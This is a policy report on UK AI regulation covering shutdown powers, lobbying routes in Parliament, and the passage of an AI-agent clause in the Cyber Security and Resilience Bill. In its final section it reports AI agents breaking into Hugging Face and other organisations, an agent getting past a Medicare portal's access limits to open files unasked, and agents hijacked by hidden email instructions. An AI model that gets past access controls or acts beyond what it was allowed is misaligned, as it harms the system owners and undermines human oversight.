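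The damage could spread widely because many organisations share the same few suppliers. According to UK Parliament, Dame Chi Onwurah cited a Competition and Markets Authority estimate in the June debate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market. Under the peers' clause, an operator would also have to complete an incident report and put safeguards in place before restarting. A hospital might therefore wait days for its records because of a fault in software it had never used.

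The next morning, the agent is offline in Britain, but the accounts it created still exist. Every customer has to find and delete them, because issuing an order cannot remove them.

Shutting down British equipment would make more sense if the agent were running on it. Even then, disconnecting particular machines would be better than disconnecting a whole building. Many data centres rent space to hundreds of companies, and the operator can usually cut the power to one customer's equipment without affecting the others.

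### Arguments about British powers

Critics of the shutdown clause object that British orders can't stop training in other countries. Hale (2026) makes this objection most bluntly in the headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, which adds that these will be "created in the US". This is a strong argument against a British ban on superintelligence or a power to pause training, which would mainly affect Google DeepMind. It is much weaker against suspending a service, because in the scenario above the orders to hospitals and water companies worked even though the model was in Oregon.

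Supporters reply that a British law could set a precedent. It might, though American legislators are already considering their own AI Kill Switch Act. A better argument is that having a legal power would make people prepare. The 09:00 call would go much faster if AISI had the number of someone at the developer who could switch the agent off. But ministers don't need a new law to get that contact now, or to hold an exercise next spring with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the main cloud companies.

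Ministers may also act too late. By the time someone has to switch a system off entirely, "the warning signs have already been missed", according to a comment quoted by TechRound. Ministers could act sooner on weaker evidence, but they would make more mistakes. Suppose one alarming incident in 500 is a real emergency. If officials' test catches 90 per cent of real emergencies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other incidents, there will be about 11 false alarms for every emergency it catches. That might be acceptable when an order suspends one agent for an afternoon, but not when it turns off a data centre. Ministers should therefore need stronger evidence for orders that would do more harm if mistaken.

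Broad powers are also open to abuse. The peers' definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so a future minister might use the power beyond its purpose, to shut down a service used by protesters. The High Court and the report to Parliament offer some protection, but only after the minister has acted.

The government's own amendments allow more secrecy, because ministers could forbid a company to reveal that it had received an order if they thought this necessary and proportionate for national security. In February a minister told MPs that some part of Parliament would be able to examine even redacted orders. According to UK Parliament, a letter nine days later said only that this was the default, with an exception for national security. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which already sees secret material, could review any order that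 ministers kept from the rest of Parliament.

A shutdown system could also be a target. A hostile state that got into the secure line between the minister and the data centres could use it to shut the centres down. In June MPs worried about a similar risk from hidden switches in Chinese buses and energy equipment.

### Models that nobody can recall

These orders work only if someone can carry them out, and nobody can once a developer has published a model's parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a fast office connection can download in under half an hour. Ministers could order British hosting companies to delete their copies, which would make the model less convenient to use in the UK but would do little to stop a determined criminal.

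The most useful measures therefore come before publication. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers for three months, watching for misuse and withdrawing the model if necessary. Testers could try to remove the safeguards, since other people will certainly try after publication. A regulator could have the power to delay publication during this work.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, some of them at AISI, filtered out text related to biological weapons. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. But the models were small, and could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

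None of these measures would bind a Chinese laboratory, so Britain would still need defences that work whatever model an attacker uses, such as the DNA screening discussed above and quick repairs to faulty software.

### What could pass in one session

A power to make British essential services stop using a dangerous AI service has the best chance of becoming law in the current session. The government drafted it, and a bill is already in Parliament. American companies and officials have less reason to resist because the orders would go to British organisations. A mistaken order would also be easy to reverse. Campaigners could still improve the power by asking ministers to confirm that "services" includes AI models and agents, and to put hospitals, water companies and banks in the first set of regulations so that nobody has to draft a list during an attack.

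An order suspending a developer's service throughout Britain would be harder to get. It would protect the shops and accountants as well as the hospitals, but ministers have already rejected something similar. A version that lasted 72 hours, applied to one named service and excluded data centres would avoid most of the practical objections. That version and a power to delay an open-weight release for 30 days would both suit the AI Safety and Security Bill that the business committee wants in the next session.

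A power to pause training would need a regulator with staff who could judge an unfinished model, and it would have little effect on most developers unless other countries had similar rules. One parliamentary session is probably too short to put these in place. A ban on superintelligence has the same difficulty, and it still needs a definition that a court could apply before the system exists.

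## Taking a proposal through Whitehall and Parliament

Most proposals should start with the official who works on the subject. That person can explain within days why an idea won't work, or put it to a minister without a vote. The other routes are slower and more public, and many end with a minister asking the same official for advice.

### Officials, special advisers and ministers

The right official has been harder to find since Burnham abolished DSIT, but consultation papers and the memoranda accompanying secondary legislation usually name a contact. The first email should include the one-page proposal and ask something the official can answer, such as whether the department already has the power it needs. It is best sent before the department publishes a position, because afterwards the official has to defend that position. A request for the assumptions behind a cost estimate is a good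 sign, since it may mean that someone is writing advice. More often, officials stop replying after a friendly meeting, sometimes because they have moved to another job.

A special adviser needs to know who will praise the minister, who will complain and what the minister could announce. It helps if officials have already said the proposal is workable. The best result is that the minister asks for formal advice by a set date. An adviser's support helps little once the minister has gone, as many people found in July.

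AI companies meet ministers far more often than campaigners do. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, counts at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At DSIT, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all organisations outside the industry had 28 combined. ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers, so the figures don't measure influence. But a minister has probably heard the industry's objections to a proposal before meeting its author.

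### Consultations and select committee inquiries

A consultation response should answer the department's questions in the order they are asked and add evidence that officials don't have, such as what a rule would cost a particular laboratory. It works best while ministers are still choosing between options. Ideally, the government changes its proposal and explains the change in its published response. The most common mistake is to send a campaign's standard text, which officials count once and set aside.

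Consultations are more useful for stopping bad proposals than for starting good ones. In the consultation on copyright and AI that closed in February 2025, only about 3 per cent of people who used the online form supported the ministers' preferred option. A year later the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Musicians, newspapers and peers had also campaigned loudly against the original option, so the change was not due to the responses alone.

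Select committees want short written evidence that fits the inquiry's terms and hasn't appeared elsewhere. A useful submission includes a recommendation the committee could copy and a question it could put to a minister. The business committee published *Guardrails for growth* only five weeks after opening its AI security inquiry, so a group that began its research when the inquiry opened would have struggled to finish in time.

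Meg Russell and Meghan Benton examined seven Commons committees for *Selective Influence* (2011). Governments accepted about 40 per cent of the committees' recommendations, and about a third of the recommendations for significant policy change succeeded. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, but recommendations succeed more often than the reputation of select committees suggests.

A committee's chair can also get an answer without an inquiry. Liam Byrne wrote to the AI minister about regulation on 16 September, and Narayan (2026) replied a week later. Byrne had apparently heard that Narayan had written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. Narayan said he had instead written a newspaper article, which he enclosed. He also said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them.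 On the day Burnham announced his four guardrails, Byrne (2026) said in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the committee's report had set out many of the same principles. The two do overlap, though Byrne has an obvious interest in saying so.

### Amending a bill

The earlier an outsider gets involved, the more of a bill they can change.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can still do |
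|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Ministers settle the policy and their drafters write the bill | Change the policy itself, through officials or a consultation |
| First reading | The House publishes the bill without debating it | Check the text and send problems to the bill team |
| Second reading | Members debate the principles but can't amend the text | Brief speakers so that a minister has to respond to a gap |
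| Committee | In the Commons, a small group of MPs goes through the bill, usually after taking evidence if it started there; in the Lords, any peer can join in | Send evidence and suggest amendments that test the wording |
| Report | The whole House considers amendments; in the Commons, the Speaker selects which ones | Find supporters in several parties for a narrower amendment |
| Third reading | MPs hold a final debate; peers can still tidy the text | Check that promised changes have appeared |
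| Exchanges between the Houses, or "ping-pong" | Each House considers the other's changes until they agree | Suggest a compromise on the words still in dispute |

An outsider needs an MP or peer to propose an amendment, and should give them the wording, a two-sentence explanation and a short speaking note. Parliament's clerks will help the member draft it. The text can be short. One amendment to the cyber bill, from Baroness Neville-Jones, reads: "leave out “capable of having” and insert “likely to have”". According to UK Parliament, it would narrow the definition of an incident, so some near misses would no longer count. Opponents can use the same procedure, and a campaigner should read their amendments.

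An amendment is out of scope if it deals with a subject that the bill doesn't cover. In the Commons, the Speaker or the committee's chair decides this on the clerks' advice. In the Lords, the clerks advise but the House decides. For example, the Conservative MP Damian Hinds introduced a backbench bill in June that, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026), would register the operators of certain automated software and give them duties, including on how the software gets access to other people's online material. An amendment adding a duty to report software that breaks into a website might be in scope, but one adding a duty to test AI models for help with biological weapons almost certainly wouldn't be, even if the same company ran the software and built the models. An amendment that requires new public spending faces a further obstacle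 in the Commons, because only a minister can ask the House to authorise the money.

MPs voted on three amendments to the cyber bill on 16 June and rejected them all, the closest by 84 votes, according to a summary by the MP Valerie Vaz. Russell and Gover's study of amendments suggests that getting a minister to adopt an idea is usually a better aim than trying to win a vote.

A peer can advance a proposal by tabling it as an amendment in committee and then withdrawing it. The minister has to reply in public, so officials and lawyers must first work out what is wrong with the amendment and whether the problem behind it is real. The peer can bring it back at report stage, when the House of Lords can vote on it. The government has no majority there, so the minister may find it easier to offer something in return for the withdrawal, such as a meeting, guidance or a government amendment. Baroness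 Kidron and a group of bereaved parents wanted coroners to be able to find out what children had seen online before they died. Ministers eventually wrote their own version of the proposal, which became section 101 of the Online Safety Act.

A minister's promise to "reflect" on an amendment is almost worthless, but a promise to bring forward a government amendment at the next stage is valuable because peers can check within weeks whether it has been kept. A minister's clear statement of what a clause means can also matter. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1993), courts have been able to consult such statements when an Act is ambiguous. The campaigner should write down the exact words that day and get the peer to confirm them in a letter to the minister.

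### Lord Holmes and private members' bills

If no government bill is suitable, a backbencher can introduce a private member's bill. In the Commons, the best chance is through the ballot at the start of each session, which gives 20 MPs priority for debates on Fridays. The winners have only a few weeks to choose a subject, so a campaigner with a short, finished bill can be very useful to them. The Lords also holds a ballot. Lord Tarassenko's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body was unsuccessful in this year's Lords ballot, according to Parallel Parliament.

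Alex Sobel used a third method, the ten minute rule, to introduce his superintelligence bill on 8 September. The ten minute rule lets an MP make a short speech in the chamber at a busy time of day. On Fridays, bills introduced this way come after the ballot winners' bills, and one MP shouting "object" can stop a bill that the House hasn't had time to debate.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has got further than most with his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and required businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* records that it was introduced in the Lords on 22 November 2023 and had its second reading on 22 March 2024 and its third on 10 May. It skipped a detailed committee stage. The bill lapsed when Parliament closed for the general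 election two weeks after third reading, before MPs had debated it.

The bill had still given other people something specific to react to. Outside groups sent briefings to peers before the second reading, and a minister met Holmes at every stage. In *Motion*, his third reading speech, Holmes also thanked the Labour and Liberal Democrat front benches for supporting all the bill's principles. Labour was then in opposition. He reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, under a Labour government, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading. An opposition party risks very little by supporting a bill, so a campaigner should ask what the party would do in its first year in office and get the answer in writing.

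Holmes then tried other methods. In February 2026 he gave parliamentarians a one-page briefing, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), with codes linking to the full bill and a report of supporting evidence. In it he asks for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill", which would mean little to an official without the linked text. But the format is good, because a busy MP can read one page and a sceptical researcher can check the rest. In June he led a debate on the subject, and he later sought to amend the cyber bill. His bill hasn't changed the law, but it has made him the peer people consult about AI regulation.

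### Questions and debates

A parliamentary question is the easiest way to get a fact on the record. Government departments normally answer written questions within about two weeks, and an MP or peer needs only the wording and a sentence on why it matters. Asking what "steps" a department is taking usually gets a description of its existing work. According to Parallel Parliament, one such question about superintelligence in December 2025 received the answer that its development "must be taken seriously", followed by an account of AISI's role. It would be better to ask for a specific fact, such as how many frontier models AISI tested before release last year, or whether the business secretary has the power to add AISI to the whistleblowing list. Ministers can refuse to answer, but a refusal may interest a committee chair.

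For more urgent matters, peers can ask topical questions or, with permission, a private notice question, which a minister answers in the House that day. In October the Lords authorities said they had no plans for a regular question time on AI, according to UK Parliament.

A debate raises more points for a minister to answer, but also gives them more ways to avoid answering. Holmes's debate in June lasted an hour, and most speakers had about two minutes. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, was near the end of her reply when Lord Harper noticed that seven minutes remained and asked why the government had dropped its promised law. She gave the government's usual defence of relying on existing regulators. The exchange, which Parallel Parliament has in full, is a good reason to give a friendly peer one follow-up question rather than five opening points.

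On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate on regulating advanced AI, which Davies (2026) describes in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. He called for binding rules and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek international ones. Eleven days later Burnham promised to seek an agreement, but the Department for Work and Pensions had suffered a cyber attack in the meantime, so the debate may not have prompted his promise. The debate did give Lake a reason to press the point again, and Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that he did.

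### Party manifestos

The next general election must take place by August 2029, so parties will probably settle their manifestos in 2028 or early 2029. Labour consults through its National Policy Forum, Liberal Democrat members vote on policy at conferences, and the Conservatives leave most decisions to the leader's team. Each party needs a sentence for the manifesto, a costing and a reply to the most likely attack.

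A manifesto promise gives a bill some protection in the Lords, who by convention do not vote down a government's manifesto bill at second reading. But this doesn't help if ministers never introduce the bill, as with Labour's 2024 promise on AI. A better promise would specify the power and the body that will hold it, and set the first session of the new parliament as the deadline. The campaigner should also offer officials a draft before the election, when the civil service holds authorised talks with opposition parties about their plans.

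### ControlAI's public campaign

Public campaigning is most useful when officials accept that a proposal would work but ministers see no reason to act. It needs a simple request, people willing to contact their MPs, and money. A petition on Parliament's website gets a government response at 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers it for debate at 100,000. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence and to agree safe AI development* is a current example. Such petitions often end with a reply restating existing policy.

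ControlAI began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024, with about three staff working on this and no existing contacts. By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, it had 125 signatories, of whom 93 were at Westminster (roughly one in 15 MPs and peers) and 32 were in the devolved legislatures, whose members can't vote on a Westminster bill. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the latest published figure, "more than 125", on 30 July.

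The signatories endorsed a short statement citing experts who want reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They agreed that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asked Britain to deliver the "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" that it had promised. The statement doesn't mention a ban, which ControlAI began asking for later, as its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) explains. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Burnham to support Sobel's bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The number who signed this letter is a better measure of support in Parliament for a ban than the number who signed the earlier statement.

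The campaign's meetings were far more effective than its emails. Nearly half the parliamentarians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. Supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. A small group should therefore spend most of its time on meetings. These figures come largely from ControlAI, and lgonza belongs to an organisation that collaborates with it.

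Two Lords debates followed, and Sobel proposed the shutdown amendment and then the bill. ControlAI had written the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Ministers accepted neither the amendment nor the bill. But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that when they refused to back the bill, they said they were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, so it is hard to say how much ControlAI contributed to that concession.

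lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually quickly. The comparison with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is less flattering. That campaign began in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and collected the signatures of 412 MPs on a parliamentary motion. The Climate Change Act passed in 2008. Friends of the Earth had far more staff, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, also backed the bill, so Labour ministers risked looking slower than their rivals. No party leader has yet put Burnham in that position on AI.

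### Quiet work and public pressure

The Ada Lovelace Institute works mostly through research, briefings and evidence. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set it up and pays for much of its work. In the June debate, Lord Clement-Jones cited its finding that 89 per cent of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, the kind of number a peer with two minutes to speak can use immediately. Holmes also quoted the institute in the debate and in his one-page briefing. The institute has wanted stronger regulation for years, but ministers hadn't created the regulator by early December, so on the largest question it has had no more success than ControlAI.

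Officials can agree with a proposal made without publicity for years without a minister giving it any time. Public pressure can make ministers act, but campaigners have little control over what ministers then do. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which ministers rushed through Parliament after a series of dog attacks, is still a common example of the kind of law that can result.

The events of November are better evidence for working inside government than for public campaigning. According to LBC, Burnham credited Narayan with greatly improving his colleagues' understanding of AI, and neither the cyber attack nor AISI's letter was part of a public campaign. But most outsiders can't write to the Prime Minister with AISI's authority, and Parliament's worry may have made the letter harder to ignore.

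A small group with a technical proposal, such as the whistleblowing order, should raise it privately first and go public only if ministers refuse or stop replying. A group seeking a new regulator will need public pressure at some point, because ministers must give up parliamentary time for it. Private discussions and public campaigning often work better when separate organisations handle them, since an official may be reluctant to share early thinking with someone who has just criticised the minister in public.

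### What makes MPs and officials use research

For *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), Caroline Kenny and colleagues at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) and University College London surveyed and interviewed MPs, peers and staff, and observed select committees. Participants valued research that came from a trusted source, related to current business, arrived in time and was easy to understand. In a 2014 review of 145 studies of policymakers, mostly in health, Kathryn Oliver and colleagues similarly found that contact between researchers and officials helped research get used, while late or inaccessible research was a common barrier.

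Most of this evidence records what people say influences them, which may not be accurate. Few MPs would admit to using a weak report because a friend wrote it, for example. A 2021 paper by Jonas Hjort and colleagues measured behaviour instead, in an experiment with Brazilian mayors. Mayors who heard about research showing that reminder letters help to collect taxes were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But the letters were cheap and the mayors already had the power to send them, so research recommending a new national regulator might have much less effect.

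POST also offers fellowships in which researchers spend a few months writing briefings inside Parliament, and departments sometimes take outside experts on secondment. Fellows and secondees learn when decisions are made and whom to call. They work for Parliament or the department during that time, so they can't use the role to promote their home organisation's proposal.

### The rules on lobbying, charities and money

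A charity in England and Wales may campaign for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purposes, according to the Charity Commission's guidance. Political activity can't be the charity's only continuing activity. The charity must never support a party or candidate, though it may support a policy that a party also supports. A public safety charity could therefore campaign for incident reporting, but couldn't tell people to vote for whoever promises it.

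The Lobbying Act 2014 requires VAT-registered consultant lobbyists to join a public register if they contact ministers or permanent secretaries for paying clients, and to name those clients every quarter. It doesn't cover a company's own lobbyists, or contact with special advisers, backbenchers or most officials. lgonza found 12 AI organisations whose lobbying firms were on the register, but this count leaves out companies that lobby only through their own staff. Scotland's separate register for lobbying its parliament does include in-house lobbyists.

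**Elections.** Campaigners who aren't standing for election must notify the Electoral Commission before spending more than £10,000 on regulated activity in the year before a general election. At the 2024 election, the limits for registered campaigners added up to about £762,000 across the UK, with no more than £17,553 in any one constituency. A leaflet listing which candidates had signed an AI pledge might count as regulated activity if people could reasonably see it as an attempt to influence votes, but a briefing for officials on model testing normally wouldn't. Because the year is counted back from polling day, a surprise election can bring past spending under the rules, so groups should keep records all the time. The commission's website has the current figures.

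**Funding.** No general law requires think tanks or campaign groups to name their donors. MPs must register donations and other support worth more than £1,500, including the free use of a researcher, and can't take payment to raise an issue in Parliament. Anyone directed by a foreign state to influence British politics must usually register under a scheme that began in July 2025, but an ordinary grant from an American AI company doesn't require registration.

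Groups should go further than the law requires and name their large donors on the first page of their evidence. Readers would judge a paper against mandatory testing differently if they knew OpenAI had paid for it. The same applies to groups that want stricter rules, such as ControlAI, whose backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM. His money doesn't make the group's arguments wrong, but an MP who learns about it from a journalist will wonder what else the group left out.

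### A sample year

This calendar follows the whistleblowing proposal through 2027. The order comes first, and the amendment waits for a suitable bill.

| Month | Work | Dates to watch |
|---|---|---|
| January | Send the one-page version to officials in the Cabinet Office and the business department; respond to the whistleblowing consultation if it is still open | Government reply to *Guardrails for growth* due mid-month |
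| February | Settle the order's wording with officials; if the reply avoids the subject of whistleblowers, ask the committee's chair to write to the minister | Wording agreed by 28 February |
| March | Brief the special advisers; ask an MP to put down a written question about the order | Last good moment to correct the costs |
| April | Answer the lawyers' queries and agree how AISI will handle reports | Announcements slow down before the May local elections |
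| May | Minister signs the order and lays it before Parliament | By about 20 May, to allow five weeks |
| June | Tell staff at AI companies about the new route | Order in force by 30 June |
| July | Look for a bill that could carry the amendment; offer the draft to winners of the private members' ballot | Depends on the next King's Speech, which has no announced date |
| August | Redraft the amendment to fit the bill; prepare a one-page briefing | Parliament in recess |
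| September | Find sponsors in at least three parties; meet policy staff at the conferences | Conference season, into October |
| October | Propose the amendment in committee, if there is a bill | Minister's reply, and any promise |
| November | Negotiate the wording before report stage | G20 summit in Manchester, 27–28 November |
| December | Check what the minister promised and how many reports AISI has received | Decide whether to continue |

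The summit dates come from IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Ministers working on AI will have little time for anything else that month. If neither department has accepted responsibility for the order by the end of March, the group should ask the committee's chair to raise the matter publicly instead of waiting for another meeting. If the King's Speech contains no suitable bill, the group can cancel most of the autumn's work and spend the time on party manifestos.

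## How a clause on AI agents entered the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In September 2026, a minister told peers that the government would not extend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI developers. On 26 October, the House of Lords amended the bill to add a government clause on incidents caused by AI agents. The clause gives ministers powers but does not put a general safety duty on developers, so the peers who had pressed for AI to be included got only part of what they wanted. Still, ministers changed their position in less than eight weeks, after putting off legislation on frontier AI for two years.

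| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | The Commons passes the bill without a clause on AI agents |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 14 July | Lords second reading |
| 1 September | Lords Grand Committee begins; during this stage the minister refuses to bring AI developers into scope |
| 12 October | Narayan says the government will consider how the bill could cover AI risks |
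| 19 October | The government tables its clause |
| 26 October | The Lords adopt the clause at report stage |
| 2 November | Lords third reading |
| 24 November | MPs debate the bill again |
| 30 November | The bill is still before Parliament |

The dates of the stages up to September come from UK Parliament. ITPro was still calling the bill "upcoming" on about 1 December.

### What the agents did

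The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of the year's incidents. According to ITPro, OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and reached its production database. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, and no criminal or hostile state was directing them. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Peers held their second reading debate after the attack had ended but before the public knew about it. Anthropic then checked its own agents and found that four versions of its Claude models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

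The Australian incident did less damage, but it involved a government's own website. In LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*, Narayan describes an OpenAI agent that was looking for information about public spending on medicines. It reached a Medicare portal that restricted what it could see, so it found another way in and opened files without permission, though nobody had asked it to. According to Narayan, the Australian government knows of no access to medical records and has found no sign of a wider breach.

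Much less is known about the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham told MPs that AI tools had "enabled" it, but he inferred this from the attack's speed and nature before investigators had finished, as 10 Downing Street also makes clear. Skilled attackers can also move quickly with ordinary automated tools. The department took services offline as a precaution, and LBC reports no evidence that the attackers took personal data. Even if investigators confirm that AI was involved, the new clause may not cover an attack like this, because a criminal whose AI agent follows instructions has not lost control of it.

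### From refusal to adoption

By late August peers had tabled several amendments that could have brought AI developers into the bill. The explanatory note to Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones's amendment on AI products, described above, mentioned AI agents. The cyber rules exempt digital providers with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover. Kidron proposed letting the data protection regulator or AISI lift this exemption for a provider whose service posed a risk out of proportion to its size. Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough's amendment would have covered any company that "creates software for distribution". It did not mention AI, but it might have included many AI developers.

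Ministers' public position began to shift soon after Grand Committee started. Narayan told MPs on 7 September that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. He went further on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that this was his first speech since his job was raised to Cabinet level, and that he used the Australian incident to argue that Britain's own defences would probably be breached. He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control.

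On the same day, he promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and more use of frontier AI to defend government networks. Two pilot schemes had already used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. He was much more cautious about the cyber bill. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) records that the government would "explore" strengthening the bill and work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

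The government tabled its clause seven days later. That was too little time to consult operators properly and barely enough to draft a clause and get other departments to agree to it, so officials had almost certainly started work before the speech.

### Why ministers changed their minds

The attack on Hugging Face probably made ministers more willing to act, but it doesn't explain why they acted in October and not in September. Miller writes that the attack is "widely seen" as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. But it had been public for more than six weeks when Grand Committee began, and the minister still refused to bring developers into scope.

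The Australian incident is a better explanation for the timing. Narayan chose it as the example, and other ministers could easily imagine the same thing happening to a British department. But ministers also look for examples to justify decisions they have already made.

Peers could defeat the government on AI amendments at report stage, so it had good reason to offer something by 26 October. They may also have influenced what it offered. The clause is less like Kidron's amendment than several from Baroness Harding, who wanted regulated companies to send a final report on each incident, including its likely cause, within a month of their full notification. One of her amendments would have let AISI ask for an interim report. Telecompaper describes the purpose of the government's clause as learning from AI incidents, which is much the same aim.

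Outside experts had raised the problem much earlier. In written evidence to the Commons committee on the bill, published by UK Parliament, one group listed the provisions on gathering information about incidents among its most urgent concerns and proposed changes to six parts of the bill. MPs finished the committee stage in February, and ministers produced nothing on AI agents for almost eight months. The evidence didn't persuade ministers to seek a clause, though it may have helped officials once ministers wanted one. An open letter from 100 companies may have helped too. Mondaq reports that the signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that attacks run by AI would become more widespread within months. Having signed it, they would have found it awkward to oppose a modest clause on AI incidents.

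The date when officials first asked parliamentary counsel to draft the clause would be the best evidence of how much each of these mattered. If it was before 16 July, officials were planning the clause before the attack on Hugging Face became public. A date in late July or August would suggest that the attack prompted them, and that the minister's refusal in committee didn't reflect work already under way. If it was after Grand Committee began, the peers' debate and the Australian incident are more likely causes. The letter asking other departments to agree to the clause would also help, because it would have had to give reasons. Anyone can request these papers under the Freedom of Information Act, but departments often withhold papers on policymaking. A former member of the bill team might give the date sooner.

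Until then, the most plausible account is that the incidents made ministers want to act, report stage made them hurry, and officials chose a measure that would not antagonise American developers. The peers deserve credit for continuing to raise the subject after the minister refused. A campaigner who treated that refusal as final would have stopped before the seven weeks in which the clause was probably written.

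### What the clause covers

Miller says the clause lets the government gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Smith says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers run tests and punish those that refuse. Both could be right, because Miller describes when the government can use the power and Smith describes what it could then do. A narrow trigger would give some protection against misuse of wide powers, but only if the regulations that follow keep it narrow.

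What the clause covers depends largely on how those regulations define an AI agent. A program that answers a customer's question and then issues a refund takes two actions with little human direction. If that makes it an agent, the clause covers thousands of ordinary products. If an agent has to plan its own work over many steps, a simple program that wipes a database in one step might be left out.

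The phrase "loss of oversight or control" is also harder to apply than it looks. The word "or" is useful because it covers both a company that sees its agent doing damage but can't stop it and one that could stop the agent but isn't watching. But Miller points out that "you can't lose oversight you never had". A company that never monitored its agent could argue that the clause doesn't apply, while a more careful company whose monitoring failed would have to answer questions. The regulations could prevent this by treating a failure to set up reasonable oversight as a loss of it. They should also specify what happens when an outsider hijacks an agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email it reads, since the company has then both lost control and been attacked.

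The bill's duties fall on regulated persons, so the clause's reach depends on who they are. Westminster Brief reports that the bill adds large data centres, companies that manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized providers of services such as remote IT support to the services the 2018 rules already cover, which include hospitals. The bill also lets regulators designate critical suppliers. A developer of AI models isn't a regulated person just because it develops them. As introduced, the bill set maximum fines of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for breaches of the main duties, but these fines don't apply to companies that have no duties under the bill.

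### Reporting incidents and near misses

Under the bill, regulated companies must give an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. Investigators will rarely know by then why an agent behaved as it did. A&O Shearman, whose lawyers have worked on recent attacks by AI agents, warns that early accounts "tend to harden into the record", along with any mistakes made by the AI tools that companies now use to investigate. Baroness Harding's month would therefore be especially useful for incidents involving agents.

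The bill treats near misses inconsistently. It widens the definition of an incident to include an event "capable of having" an adverse effect, which would cover many near misses. But most companies would have to report an incident only if it has had, or is likely to have, a significant impact. If a water company stopped an agent just before it shut down a pumping station, the event could therefore count as an incident without the company having to report it.

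As the bill stood in August, data centres would face a stricter rule, under which they would also have to report an incident that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing those words. It would be better to extend the wording to every regulated company for incidents involving AI agents, because ministers have said they want to learn from near misses and the drafting already exists. Companies would object to reporting every blocked action, and some agents have dozens a day. The duty could be limited to cases where an agent got past at least one security control.

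The government also decided in October to limit information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, according to Telecompaper. British officials can still warn the United States and Australia about a faulty agent, but they might have to find another way to warn Japan or South Korea.

### Three cases

Suppose a company that tests blood for three hospital trusts lets an AI agent manage its orders. The agent deletes 4,000 of them while trying to clear a backlog, and the hospitals postpone operations. This could do a lot of harm. After a ransomware attack in 2024 on Synnovis, which tests blood for several London hospitals, those hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

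A loss of control has caused an incident here, so the clause should apply. But the company provides blood tests rather than IT services, and would probably be a regulated person only if a regulator had already designated it as a critical supplier. If no regulator had, officials would have to start with the hospitals, which would know only that the results had stopped arriving. An amendment from Lord Ravensdale would have made designation harder by ruling it out for a supplier that was critical only because it served a single essential body. That is reasonable for a supplier that a hospital can replace within a week, but few hospitals could replace their blood laboratory that quickly. The UK government plans regulations on how essential services manage their suppliers. These could include contract terms, which hospitals could use to make suppliers log what their AI agents do.

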